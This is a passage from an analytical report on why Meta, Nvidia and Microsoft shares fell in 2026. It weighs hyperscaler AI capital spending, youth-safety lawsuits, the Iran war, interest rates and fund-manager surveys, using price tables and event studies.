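The verdicts probably caused less than 31% of Meta's fall, because the whole market was down. The Nasdaq 100 lost 1.9% on 27 March, about half as much as Meta. Alphabet was down 2.2% during trading on the 26th, though it had also lost the Los Angeles case. Subtracting these two declines from Meta's losses on those days leaves about $46 a share, or 20% of its total fall.

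Even this adjusted figure is uncertain. Meta had warned in October that the youth trials "may ultimately result in a material loss," so the share price may have reflected some of the legal risk before the juries decided. But the verdicts may also have prompted some investors to sell shares they already doubted. Adam Sarhan, chief executive of 50 Park Investments, told Reuters that the verdicts were a catalyst "rather than the sole cause," and listed AI spending among the existing concerns. The starting date also matters, because the same two days account for almost half of the fall when it is measured from 30 October.

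The legal and financial worries also made each other worse. Meta could easily pay a $10 billion legal bill from $46 billion of free cash flow, but the same bill would exceed all the free cash flow analysts expected for 2026. If Meta had to make its apps less absorbing for teenagers, it would also lose some of the advertising revenue that was paying for its data centers.

Meta's shares closed above their pre-verdict price on 8 April and reached $688.55 on 17 April. Microsoft's shares also rebounded that month, so Meta's recovery does not prove that investors had stopped worrying about the lawsuits.

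### A plan to rent out computing power

The recovery did not last. By the end of June, Meta's shares were down nearly 15% for the year, according to *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026). On 1 July, Bloomberg reported that the company was developing a business to sell spare AI computing capacity, and the shares rose 9% (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*).

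That added more than $100 billion to Meta's value, based on a plan that could still change. Shareholders evidently thought the data centers would be worth more if Meta could rent them to others. If its own products disappointed, Meta could still earn something from the chips, at least while computing power was scarce.

Zuckerberg confirmed a week later that Meta was exploring the idea and said it "makes sense." But Meta had never run a cloud business, and the margins would be lower than in advertising, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg*. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the October warning, in which Meta justified higher spending by its own growing need for computing power. If Meta has capacity to spare, it may have bought too much.

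In July this was still a plan, and advertising continued to drive Meta's results. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that the company again showed more ads at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026.

### Did faster advertising growth already show a return?

Meta's defenders already saw a return on its AI spending in October 2025. Debra Aho Williamson, founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, told Newsday that the spending was "absolutely massive" but that revenue growth of 26% made it clear that AI was working in Meta's advertising products. That claim can be tested against the results a year later. The table compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 in billions of dollars, except for earnings per share. It leaves out the 2025 tax charge and a $9.9 billion charge in 2026 for settling the states' claims over youth safety. The 2026 figures come from Meta (2026) and Gerut's *Meta’s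 revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 | +26% |
| Costs | 30.7 | 41.7 | +36% |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 22.9 | +12% |
| Earnings per share | $7.25 | $7.40 | +2% |
| Capex | 19.4 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | −2.1 | |

Williamson was right that advertising would keep growing. Meta's revenue was rising by about $53 billion a year. Under the same assumptions as before, the equipment it bought in 2025 needed to bring in about $25 billion a year. If AI caused about half of the revenue growth, that equipment was bringing in enough.

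The result is less favorable when measured by profit, because higher costs took up 82 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. A calculation based on Meta's own equipment leaves out some of these costs, such as AI researchers' pay and rent for other companies' computing power. Analysts had noticed the same pattern in the summer. After the second-quarter results, they raised their forecast of Meta's 2026 revenue by 0.3% and of its expenses by 2.5%, according to S&P Global.

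Advertising growth is also weak evidence that much of Meta's newer spending, on AI models and products such as Muse, will earn back its cost. In October 2025, Meta said it expected its investments in advertising and recommendations to support revenue in 2026, but expected AI models and products to create new revenue "in the years to come." It released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, to the public only a week before the October 2026 results. Meta counted 10 million users of Muse in the United States and Canada, a small number for a company whose apps reach more than 3.5 billion people a day.

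The fear about cash proved justified. Free cash flow totaled minus $1.3 billion over the second and third quarters, and Meta now planned capex of $135–145 billion for the year, well above the March forecast. It had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend almost $50 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of the range. Its operations had generated about $33 billion in the third quarter. Meta also planned to move money from Reality Labs to AI and to create shares without voting rights, which would let it raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

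The shares nevertheless rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October. Revenue had beaten forecasts, and Meta expected $73–76 billion in the next quarter, growth of 22–27%. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that capex was also about $6 billion below expectations, so investors may have been partly relieved that Meta had spent less than they feared.

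Meta's settlement with nearly all the states could cost $18 billion over ten years. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion in a separate case about the privacy of users' data, a ruling Meta planned to appeal. The shares rose anyway, although in March they had fallen sharply over awards of less than $400 million. Investors in March probably feared costs with no clear limit, and the settlement had removed some of that uncertainty.

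Meta's share price was $682.31 in an undated Google quote, probably from September. That was 30% above the March low but 9% below the price before the October 2025 warning, although quarterly revenue had grown by about 25% over the previous year.

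## Why Nvidia entered a bear market

Nvidia sells many of the chips that the hyperscalers planned to buy with their $650 billion, yet its shares closed at $165.17 on 30 March 2026, 20% below their October record. Investors feared that the spending would soon stop growing, which would also stop Nvidia's growth. Spending kept growing in 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose 70% between the quarters ending in January and October, and its shares set new records. But by 4 December they had dropped to about $139, after renewed doubts about AI spending and a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

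### How a supplier stops growing while its customers expand

Nvidia is paid once for a chip that a hyperscaler uses for years, so its sales depend on how much equipment customers buy each year rather than how much they own. The table shows a hypothetical supplier that receives 30 cents of every dollar the four hyperscalers spend. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are assumptions, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

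| Year | Customers' capex | Growth | Supplier's sales | Customers' total purchases since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 245 | | 74 | 245 |
| 2025 | 410 | 67% | 123 | 655 |
| 2026 | 650 | 59% | 195 | 1,305 |
| 2027 | 750 | 15% | 225 | 2,055 |
| 2028 | 750 | 0% | 225 | 2,805 |

In 2027 the customers spend $100 billion more than in 2026, but the supplier's sales growth falls from 59% to 15%. In 2028 their purchases add another 36% to the total since 2024, but the supplier's sales don't grow. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

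The supplier's sales would fall if customers only maintained the capacity they had, even with every data center full and profitable. If all the equipment lasted five years, customers would replace a fifth of it each year after 2028. That would cost $561 billion a year, 25% less than they spent in 2028, and the supplier's sales would fall by the same percentage.

Investors had good reason to expect slower growth after 2026. The 2026 plans used up nearly all the hyperscalers' surplus cash, so capex could then grow only as fast as operating cash flow unless the companies borrowed or sold shares.

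Anger among the hyperscalers' shareholders was therefore a risk for Nvidia. In early February, MEXC described a fear that the companies would cut spending to please investors who doubted the return. Yet Nvidia's shares rose 7% the day after Amazon announced its $200 billion plan. The two reactions are consistent, because a bigger budget raises Nvidia's sales this year but makes later growth harder.

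### When the fall reached 20%

Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's Valuation Hits Seven-Year Low* (2026) gives a closing price for 30 March that is 43 cents below the bear-market line of $165.60. The table shows which prices produce the different percentages in news reports.

| Starting price | Ending price | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| $207, record close | about $170, during trading on 27 March | 18% |
| $207, record close | $167.46, close on 27 March | 19% |
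| $207, record close | $165.17, close on 30 March | 20% |
| about $212, highest price during a trading day in October | $167.46, close on 27 March | 21% |

The 27 March close comes from The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, March 27* (2026). It differs by a few cents from the price quoted earlier, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

MEXC probably announced a bear market too early, on 5 February. *AI Memory Rout Wipes 9% Off Nvidia Stock* (Banerjee, 2026) describes the share price as trending lower between 5 February and 30 March. If the price was higher in February than in March, Nvidia had not yet closed 20% below its record close by 5 February.

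About two-fifths of the fall came in the last few days, between 25 and 30 March, when Nvidia lost more than 9%. The Nasdaq 100 entered its correction over the same days.

### The case for Nvidia in March

Nvidia's latest results showed no sign of weaker demand. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to 25 January, up 73% from a year earlier, including $62.3 billion from its data center business. It forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

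Nvidia had also increased its commitments to suppliers from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in three months. It said this secured enough inventory and manufacturing capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters." The commitments were better evidence of demand than a forecast, because Nvidia would lose money if the orders did not come, but they also meant that a slowdown would hurt it more.

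In March, Huang projected at least $1 trillion in revenue through 2027 from two lines of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. He had seen customers' orders, which outside investors had not, although as chief executive he had an interest in projecting high revenue, and customers could still change their plans.

The shares also looked cheap. At the 30 March close, Nvidia traded at 19.9 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple in seven years. Three days earlier, The Motley Fool reported that Nvidia's multiple had fallen below the S&P 500's. Apple traded at 28.7 times earnings, although analysts expected its revenue to grow 12% in its fiscal year, compared with 71% for Nvidia.

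A low multiple can mean that investors expect profits to fall after a boom. Nvidia's price and multiple imply expected earnings of $8.30 a share. An investor who thought only $5.75 of that would last was paying 28.7 times lasting earnings, the same multiple as Apple's. Nvidia was therefore cheaper than Apple only if less than about 30% of its expected profit was temporary. Investors who expected customers to buy only enough to replace old equipment could reasonably assume a drop of that size.

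Some investors were already betting on a recovery. Banerjee noted that between 25 and 30 March, traders bought more options that pay off if Nvidia rises, relative to options that pay off if it falls. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri had repeated a buy rating on 20 March, with a price target of $245.

### Rival chips and lost customers

Nvidia could lose sales even if its customers kept increasing their budgets. Google already used chips it had designed itself, called TPUs, and MEXC listed Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI as working on their own. If the supplier in the first table received 25 cents of each dollar in 2027 instead of 30, its sales would fall 4% from 2026, to $188 billion, even though customers spent 15% more.

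A few large buyers also accounted for much of Nvidia's revenue. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that two direct customers provided 22% and 14% of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026, or about $78 billion together. These two may not be hyperscalers, because direct customers can be manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies. Nvidia had also invested in some of its customers, which made part of the demand harder to judge.

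Investors also worried about China, a risk that had little to do with whether AI spending would pay off. In February, the American government was still reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there. Companies based in China and Hong Kong had provided $19.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year, about 9% of the total.

### Why a memory-saving technique hurt a chip designer

On 24 March, Google announced TurboQuant, a compression technique that it said cut the memory an AI model needs to a sixth without making the model worse. In the following days, shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk fell about 20% and 18%. Reports that OpenAI was scaling back its data center plans added to the selling. OpenAI had made a deal in October 2025 for 40% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, and investors had seen the deal as evidence of a lasting shortage.

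The consequences for Nvidia were less clear. If a model needs less memory, one GPU may serve more users, so customers could do the same work with fewer chips. But cheaper AI also attracts more use, which can raise the number of chips they need. Nvidia buys memory to put beside its processors, so lower memory prices would reduce its costs. Banerjee argues that weaker demand for memory directly affects Nvidia's production, but this hurts Nvidia only if customers want fewer complete systems.

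Memory was still scarce in December, according to a podcast summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2026). The summary reports that Apple and the carmaker Stellantis were absorbing billions of dollars in higher costs, and that DRAM prices are expected to peak only in 2028. The March fear of a glut was therefore wrong for 2026, however much memory TurboQuant saved on individual models.

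### Above $236, then below $200

Nvidia's shares recovered in the spring. Nvidia (2026) reported on 20 May that revenue in the quarter to April grew 85% from a year earlier to $81.6 billion. It also raised its quarterly dividend from one cent a share to 25 cents and approved another $80 billion of buybacks. The shares passed $236, at least 43% above their March low and within 4% of Arcuri's target.

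Nvidia's shares then fell below $200 in June, about 15% under the new high. Duprey suggested in *Nvidia Breaks Below $200, Approaches Bear Market Territory* that investors were selling winners to raise cash for SpaceX's initial public offering, due the next day. That might explain a few days of selling, but the shares were still down in July. They were 17% below their peak, according to one headline collected in PULSE's *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Slide Sends Valuation to Pre-AI Boom Levels*. A fall to about $189 would have begun another bear market.

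Duprey also said the shares would probably not fall much further unless AI infrastructure spending slowed materially, corporate customers delayed GPU purchases, or earnings growth fell short of expectations. None of these had appeared in Nvidia's results.

### Did orders slow down?

Nvidia's revenue growth accelerated through the summer. The table shows its quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, including the July figure from Nvidia (2026).

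| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 73% | 20% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 85% | 20% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 106% | 18% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 103% | 20% |
| January 2027, forecast | 130.0 | 91% | 12% |

Nvidia beat its own revenue forecasts of $78 billion for the April quarter by 5% and about $91 billion for the July quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, by 6%. If it meets its January 2027 forecast, revenue for the fiscal year will be about $424 billion, up 96%. In March, analysts had expected growth of 71%.

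The growth came partly from bigger hyperscaler budgets. By late October, the four companies' latest capex plans for 2026 totaled roughly $730 billion, about 78% more than in 2025. In February they had planned a 59% increase. The assumption behind the March fall, that 2026 would be the last year of very fast growth, may still prove right.

The rest came from other customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides Nvidia's October-quarter data center revenue of $107.6 billion between hyperscale companies and everyone else. The 2025 figures below, in billions of dollars, are calculated from the published growth rates.

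| Customers | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale companies | 35 | 60 | 71% |
| Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses | 16 | 48 | 195% |
| Total | 51 | 108 | 110% |

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent 68% more on capex in the third quarter than a year earlier. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue grew at almost the same rate, which supports the link between their budgets and its sales. This also suggests that these customers' own chips had not yet reduced Nvidia's share of their spending. Google Cloud was taking delivery of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system.

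More than half of the increase in data center revenue came from the second group. Nvidia therefore depended less on the four hyperscalers than it had a year earlier, but not necessarily less on AI demand. Some of the smaller clouds, such as CoreWeave, rent computing power to AI laboratories or to the hyperscalers, and they have much less cash to sustain them if those customers leave.

The forecast for the January 2027 quarter is weaker than it looks, because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would grow only 4% from the October quarter. If Nvidia beat the forecast by 5–6% again, weekly revenue would grow about 10%, half the recent pace. The forecast assumes no revenue from selling data center processors to China.

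A slower quarter could result from a shortage of parts as easily as from a shortage of orders. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and it is unlikely to have made those commitments if it saw demand fading. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth outlook for the following fiscal year. Growth of 75% would bring that year's revenue to about $740 billion and the total for two fiscal years to more than $1 trillion, in line with Huang's March projection.

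Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to suppliers have made a future slowdown more dangerous. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter, and at that pace the commitments would cover more than three years. In January 2026 they had covered less than a year and a half. Nvidia will use the parts in about two years if revenue grows 75%, but if customers cut back, it could owe suppliers for parts it doesn't need.

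Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the January quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that is about $4 billion less gross profit. Expensive memory and the introduction of a new product line are both plausible reasons for the decline.

### The second bear market

Nvidia's shares set another record in October 2026 and then fell much further than they had in March, including a 9.26% drop in one day in early November. Puri (2026), in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, linked the losses to concerns about AI spending, valuations and future profits. By then the company had lost about 24% of its peak value, which was roughly $5.8 trillion, judging by later reports of its losses.

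Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put net income at $65.3 billion, about double the year before. But Nvidia's sales depend heavily on data-centre spending by a few large technology companies, so its shares can fall even as profits rise if investors expect that spending to slow.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares jumped 33% that day, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). After the week's 23% fall, that rise left the shares 2% higher than where they started. This suggests that his departure caused much of the loss, but it cannot have been the only cause, because Micron had fallen nearly 24% in the same week and AMD and Broadcom by more than 10%.

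Nvidia's accounts became a concern on 4 December, when the company delayed its quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) explains that investors could no longer rely on the earlier conclusions by management and the auditor about those controls. That is less serious than withdrawing the financial results. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought the filing indicated no misstatement, which "appears to remove the bigger risk."

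Nvidia's revenue figures remain at some risk. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that the company was re-examining whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with American rules, and any effect on its accounts. Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. If smugglers accounted for a meaningful share of sales, stricter enforcement would reduce demand even if the hyperscalers kept spending.

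Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, more than twice as much as Microsoft's had by midday. *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026) also linked the drop to OpenAI's missed revenue targets, which affected both companies. The filing delay probably explains much of the difference.

Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) put Nvidia's total loss since October at about $2.4 trillion on 7 December, when the shares fell again in early trading to around $131. Nvidia had lost nearly $1.4 trillion of that before Huang resigned. Doubts about AI spending and high valuations were therefore enough on their own to put Nvidia in a bear market, and the scandal made the fall much deeper.

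None of the three developments Duprey had listed was visible in Nvidia's results. An investor who bought at the March low and held until 4 December lost 16%, although quarterly revenue had grown 70%. At $139, the shares cost 13 times the latest quarter's annualized adjusted earnings. If Nvidia achieved its 75% growth outlook with slightly lower margins, it would earn about $16 a share, and the shares would cost less than nine times earnings. Investors were paying so little because they doubted the outlook, expected the profits not to last, or no longer trusted the company's management.

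## How much of the fall AI spending explains

About 80% of the loss in Microsoft's shares by 27 March 2026, about 75% of Nvidia's and about half of Meta's came before the war in Iran began on 28 February, so the war can't explain most of the fall in Microsoft's or Nvidia's shares. Doubts about AI spending are the most likely shared cause of the three companies' losses before the war. But those doubts don't explain why Microsoft fell more than twice as far in early 2026 as Alphabet or Amazon, which planned to spend more.

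### The war, oil, interest rates and rotation

Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes, pushed up oil prices. More expensive oil raises inflation, and central banks fight inflation with higher interest rates. By late March, Roytburg reported, investors thought American interest rates were more likely to rise than fall by the end of the year. Higher rates reduce the present value of every company's distant profits. The war, oil prices and interest rates are therefore linked, and treating them as separate causes would count some losses more than once.

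Investors were also moving money out of the largest technology companies and into energy and industrial shares, a shift known as rotation that began before the war. The table gives the date and size of each change. The VIX measures how much investors expect share prices to swing. A net overweight is the percentage of fund managers who hold more of something than their benchmark does, minus the percentage who hold less.

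| Explanation | When it appeared | Size |
|---|---|---|
| War in Iran | 28 February | VIX peaked at 35.3 on 9 March, its highest since April 2025 |
| Oil prices | After 28 February | Crude oil at about $94 a barrel on 26 March |
| Interest rates | By mid-March | Managers expecting lower short-term rates fell from 46% to 17% in a month |
| Rotation | By mid-February | Net overweight in technology fell from 19% to 5% in a month |

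The figures for the VIX and oil come from investingLive's *US stocks close sharply lower* (2026). The other two come from Bank of America's fund manager surveys, as reported in Ao's *Iran conflict drives fund managers to slash risk and hoard cash* and Atrani Capital's *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (2026).

Rotation describes what investors bought and sold but not why, so it is a weaker rival explanation than it looks. Someone who sold Microsoft to buy an oil company because data centers looked like a bad investment was both rotating and doubting AI spending. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) argued in February that rotation had started the slide in big technology shares and that "sticker shock" over the capex plans made it worse.

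Investors were also worried about interest rates before the war. In February, a net 57% of managers expected long-term rates to rise, the most in four years, according to Atrani Capital. Long-term rates matter more than short-term ones for companies whose profits lie far in the future.

### Before and after 28 February

The next table splits each share's fall at 27 February, the last trading day before the war. Microsoft's price for that day comes from Stock Alarm, Meta's from Options Analysis Suite's *META Options History* (2026) and Nvidia's from Convex Trade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*. Meta's price was recorded during the day, so it may differ slightly from the official close.

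| | 29 October | 27 February | 27 March | Fall before the war | Fall after it began | Part of total loss before the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $541 | $392.74 | $356.77 | 27% | 9% | 80% |
| Meta | $751.67 | about $640 | $525.72 | 15% | 18% | 49% |
| Nvidia | about $207 | $177.19 | $167.46 | 14% | 5% | 75% |

Meta looks like an exception because $69 of the roughly $114 it lost after 27 February came in the two days after the Los Angeles verdict. Without those two days, the wartime loss was about 20% of Meta's total, the same proportion as at Microsoft and slightly less than at Nvidia.

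The outbreak of war alone did little damage to Microsoft's shares, which were still almost exactly at their pre-war price on 18 March. They fell over the next seven trading days, while hopes of a quick peace were fading. On 26 March President Trump said the United States was unsure whether it could or would make a deal with Iran, and the Nasdaq fell 2.4%.

Splitting the fall by date does not fully separate its causes. Doubts about AI continued after the war began, with the reports about OpenAI's data centers and the fear of a glut in memory chips. The earlier losses also had causes other than the spending plans, such as the fear that AI would replace Microsoft's software. The dates do show that investors were unhappy with the spending plans before the war.

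### Apple and the big spenders

Apple was spending little on AI, so its shares give a rough idea of how much value a large technology company would have lost without heavy spending on AI. The table compares the February spending plans with each share's fall in 2026 up to 26 March, as listed by investingLive.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 ($ billion) | Rise on 2025 | Share price in 2026 to 26 March |
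|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 145 | about 26% | −24% |
| Meta | 125 | 73% | −17% |
| Alphabet | 180 | 97% | −10% |
| Amazon | 200 | 52% | −10% |
| Apple | 13 | | −7% |

Apple's shares did best, but Alphabet and Amazon were only about three percentage points behind. Meta was down about 10% for the year before it fell almost 8% on 26 March, the day after the verdict. Excluding that drop, three of the four big spenders had done only slightly worse than Apple in 2026.

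Starting the comparison at New Year leaves out the autumn, when the difference was larger. Between 29 October and the end of December, Microsoft lost about 11% and Meta about 12%, while Apple rose slightly from its end-October price, according to monthly prices from StatMuse. By about 20 February, Apple was down 3% from its end-October price, and Microsoft was down more than 26% from 29 October.

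*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also reports that Apple's shares held up better than those of several large AI-linked companies when investors worried about a bubble in late 2025 and early 2026. Its source is a page on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the share prices themselves are better evidence.

Of the four spenders, Microsoft planned the smallest increase and its shares fell furthest, while Alphabet planned the largest and its shares were among those that fell least. If investors had simply been punishing spending, shares should have tended to fall more at the companies planning larger increases.

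A common explanation, that investors forgave spending that visibly produced sales, fits Alphabet but not Amazon. CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets See Divergence in Big Tech* contrasts Alphabet, which escaped a selloff in February, with Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses were growing more slowly than Alphabet's. But AWS was also growing more slowly than Azure, and Amazon fell less than half as far as Microsoft.

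Microsoft's own problems better explain the gap. Investors feared that AI agents would replace its office software, and much of its backlog depended on OpenAI. Neither Alphabet nor Amazon had both problems. Both concern AI, but only the dependence on OpenAI raises doubts about whether data centers will pay off.

Apple's shares may also have held up for reasons unrelated to capex. Its revenue growth was improving, and investors may have seen it as a safer company to own during a war. AI spending also does not easily explain the 17% fall in Tesla's shares over the same period, since Tesla was not one of the four big spenders.

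With so few companies, luck could produce much of this pattern. If chance alone decided which of the Magnificent Seven fell least, it would be Apple one time in seven. There are also about as many explanations as companies: capex, cloud growth, office software, OpenAI and lawsuits. An analyst could fit the five falls in the table perfectly by adjusting the weight given to each explanation, without learning which explanation was right.

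### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about their opinions and investments. Managers say whether they think companies are investing too much or too little, and the bank publishes the difference in size between the two groups. They also name the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do severe damage.

| Survey | Managers and their assets | Most-named tail risk | Net share who said companies were overinvesting |
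|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 202, $550 billion | AI bubble, 45% | 20% |
| February 2026 | 162, $440 billion | AI bubble, 25% | 35% |
| March 2026 | | Geopolitical conflict, 37% | |
| April 2026 | 170, $511 billion | Geopolitical conflict, 44% | |
| November 2026 | 169, $461 billion | AI bubble, 34% | 38% |

*For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that November 2025 was the first time since August 2005 that more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. Bank of America linked that result directly to the "magnitude & financing of the AI capex boom."

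The February survey is the most useful for explaining the fall because it came after the four companies announced their plans but before the war. The net 35% was a record. Managers were more optimistic than at any time since June 2021 and expected stronger economic growth. They were cutting technology shares while feeling confident about almost everything else, so a general fear of risk does not easily explain the cuts. The survey's sample size comes from Reuters' *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* (2026).

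War then replaced AI as the main concern. Managers raised cash from 3.4% to 4.3% of their portfolios in March, the biggest monthly jump since March 2020, Ao reported. A net 7% expected a stronger economy, down from 39%. Trustnet (2026) noted that fewer managers were naming an AI bubble as the top risk because Iran dominated the news. Each manager names only one top risk, so a manager could name war instead without becoming less worried about data centers.

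These answers measure opinions, which are an imperfect guide to trades. In November 2025, 45% of managers named an AI bubble as the top risk, but the following month managers cut their cash to a record low of 3.3%, according to Morningstar's *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high*. Many apparently kept buying shares despite fearing a bubble.

The November 2026 survey shows a similar gap between opinions and fund flows. Managers' net overweight in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since 2006. But technology funds worldwide still took in a net $2.62 billion in the week to 11 November, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). The managers surveyed and the customers of those funds are different groups of investors. One manager who did act was Daniel Loeb, whose hedge fund Third Point told its investors in November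 that it had cut its holdings in chipmakers, data center companies and hyperscalers.

By then managers were also worried about debt. According to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), 38% saw hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, and 30% chose private credit. In February, 43% had named private equity and private credit. Only 16% now wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

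### How shares reacted to bigger budgets

An event study measures how a share's price moves around an announcement. Researchers estimate the return the share would usually have had given the market's move, then subtract it from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, reflects the company's own news better than the actual return does because it leaves out most market-wide causes, such as a war or a change in interest rates.

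*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, applies this method to five very large American technology companies from 2019 to 2025. It compares two-day returns after quarterly results in which management raised, lowered or kept its capex guidance. Returns were higher when management lowered guidance. Raising it had no reliable effect after adjusting for how far earnings beat or missed forecasts. Describing the spending as AI-related made no reliable difference either.

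The thesis also splits each return into the part that matches changes in analysts' profit forecasts and the remainder, and the link with capex guidance appears mainly in the remainder. This fits what happened by March 2026, when the Nasdaq 100 was falling while profit forecasts rose. But the thesis covers at most 140 quarterly announcements from five companies over seven years, and its data end before the plans that alarmed investors in 2026.

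The increases announced in 2026 produced similarly mixed reactions.

| Date | Company | New plan for 2026 | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Meta | $115–135 billion | +10% |
| 5 February | Alphabet | $175–185 billion | −0.6% |
| 6 February | Amazon | about $200 billion | −5.5% |
| 29 April | Alphabet | up to $190 billion | almost +7% after hours |
| 29 April | Meta | $125–145 billion | more than −6% after hours |
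| 29 April | Microsoft | about $190 billion | little changed after hours |
| 23 July | Alphabet | up to $205 billion | more than −7% |

The figure for Amazon's reaction comes from CRE Daily, while Reuters put it at 7%. The April reactions come from Gerut (2026) and are especially informative because three companies raised their budgets on the same evening. The war, the oil price and interest rates were the same for all three, so they cannot explain the gap of about 13 percentage points between Alphabet and Meta. Higher spending alone cannot explain it either. The Wealth Advisor (2026) quotes Meta attributing its increase mainly to more expensive components, which would mean shareholders pay more without getting more computing power.

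*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), another event study, examined share prices around 24 February, when investors feared that AI agents would take over more of the work of software and service companies. Shares fell most at companies whose revenue was most directly threatened. The paper describes this result as exploratory, and it does not clearly apply to Microsoft, whose shares gained nearly 1% over the three days from 23 to 25 February.

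### The rally from March to October

Microsoft and Meta closed above their pre-war prices on 14 April, about two weeks before they published new results. Nvidia also ended April above its pre-war price. Microsoft had recovered its wartime loss but was still about 27% below its October price.

That fits a temporary fall caused by the war on top of a more lasting loss of confidence in Microsoft. It isn't proof, because investors still feared the war. In the April survey, 44% of managers named geopolitical conflict as the biggest tail risk. Some buyers may simply have thought the shares had become cheap.

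Fund managers' confidence returned quickly after that. Their net overweight in shares rose from 13% to 50% in May, the largest monthly jump in the survey's history (Trustnet, 2026). In early July, after an interim deal to end the war, managers were more optimistic about both AI-linked spending and the economy, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fund managers turn optimistic as recession fears ease* (2026).

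The Nasdaq 100 rose 35% from its March correction to its October record, while the four companies raised their spending plans. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts their combined guidance at $720–740 billion as of 30 October, with a midpoint about 12% above the February plans. The rally suggests that higher planned spending alone was not enough to drive share prices down.

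Investors' doubts in March could have been real despite the later rally. Analysts raised their profit forecasts sharply between March and October, so investors had better evidence that customers wanted AI. They could worry about the budget in March and accept a larger one in September because by then they had learned more about sales.

### The falls in June, July and October

In June, Amazon and Alphabet shares fell about 5% in one day, and chipmakers led the market lower the next day. Newsday (2026) reported that investors were questioning whether AI could earn enough to justify the spending. But technology shares in the S&P 500 had just gained nearly 27% in three months. Brock Weimer, an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones, saw no clear trigger for the fall and thought investors were mainly taking profits.

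Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson gave a different explanation in NPR's *Is AI 'one big bubble?'* (2026). He thought investors kept swinging between believing that AI would make every company a winner and believing that the spending was a waste. If he was right, minor news could cause a large fall without much changing the likely return on a data center.

The July fall is stronger evidence that investors were reacting to the spending. One early report on Alphabet's second-quarter results showed its shares down only slightly, but they fell more than 7% on 23 July, their worst day in over a year. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*, report that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 82%, far more than analysts expected. But Alphabet had also raised its capex forecast, and its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since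 it went public in 2004.

Good sales no longer protected the company with the strongest cloud growth. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had once welcomed higher capital spending but now preferred less of it. The July reaction makes it more likely that spending contributed to Alphabet's larger fall in October, alongside the slowdown in search.

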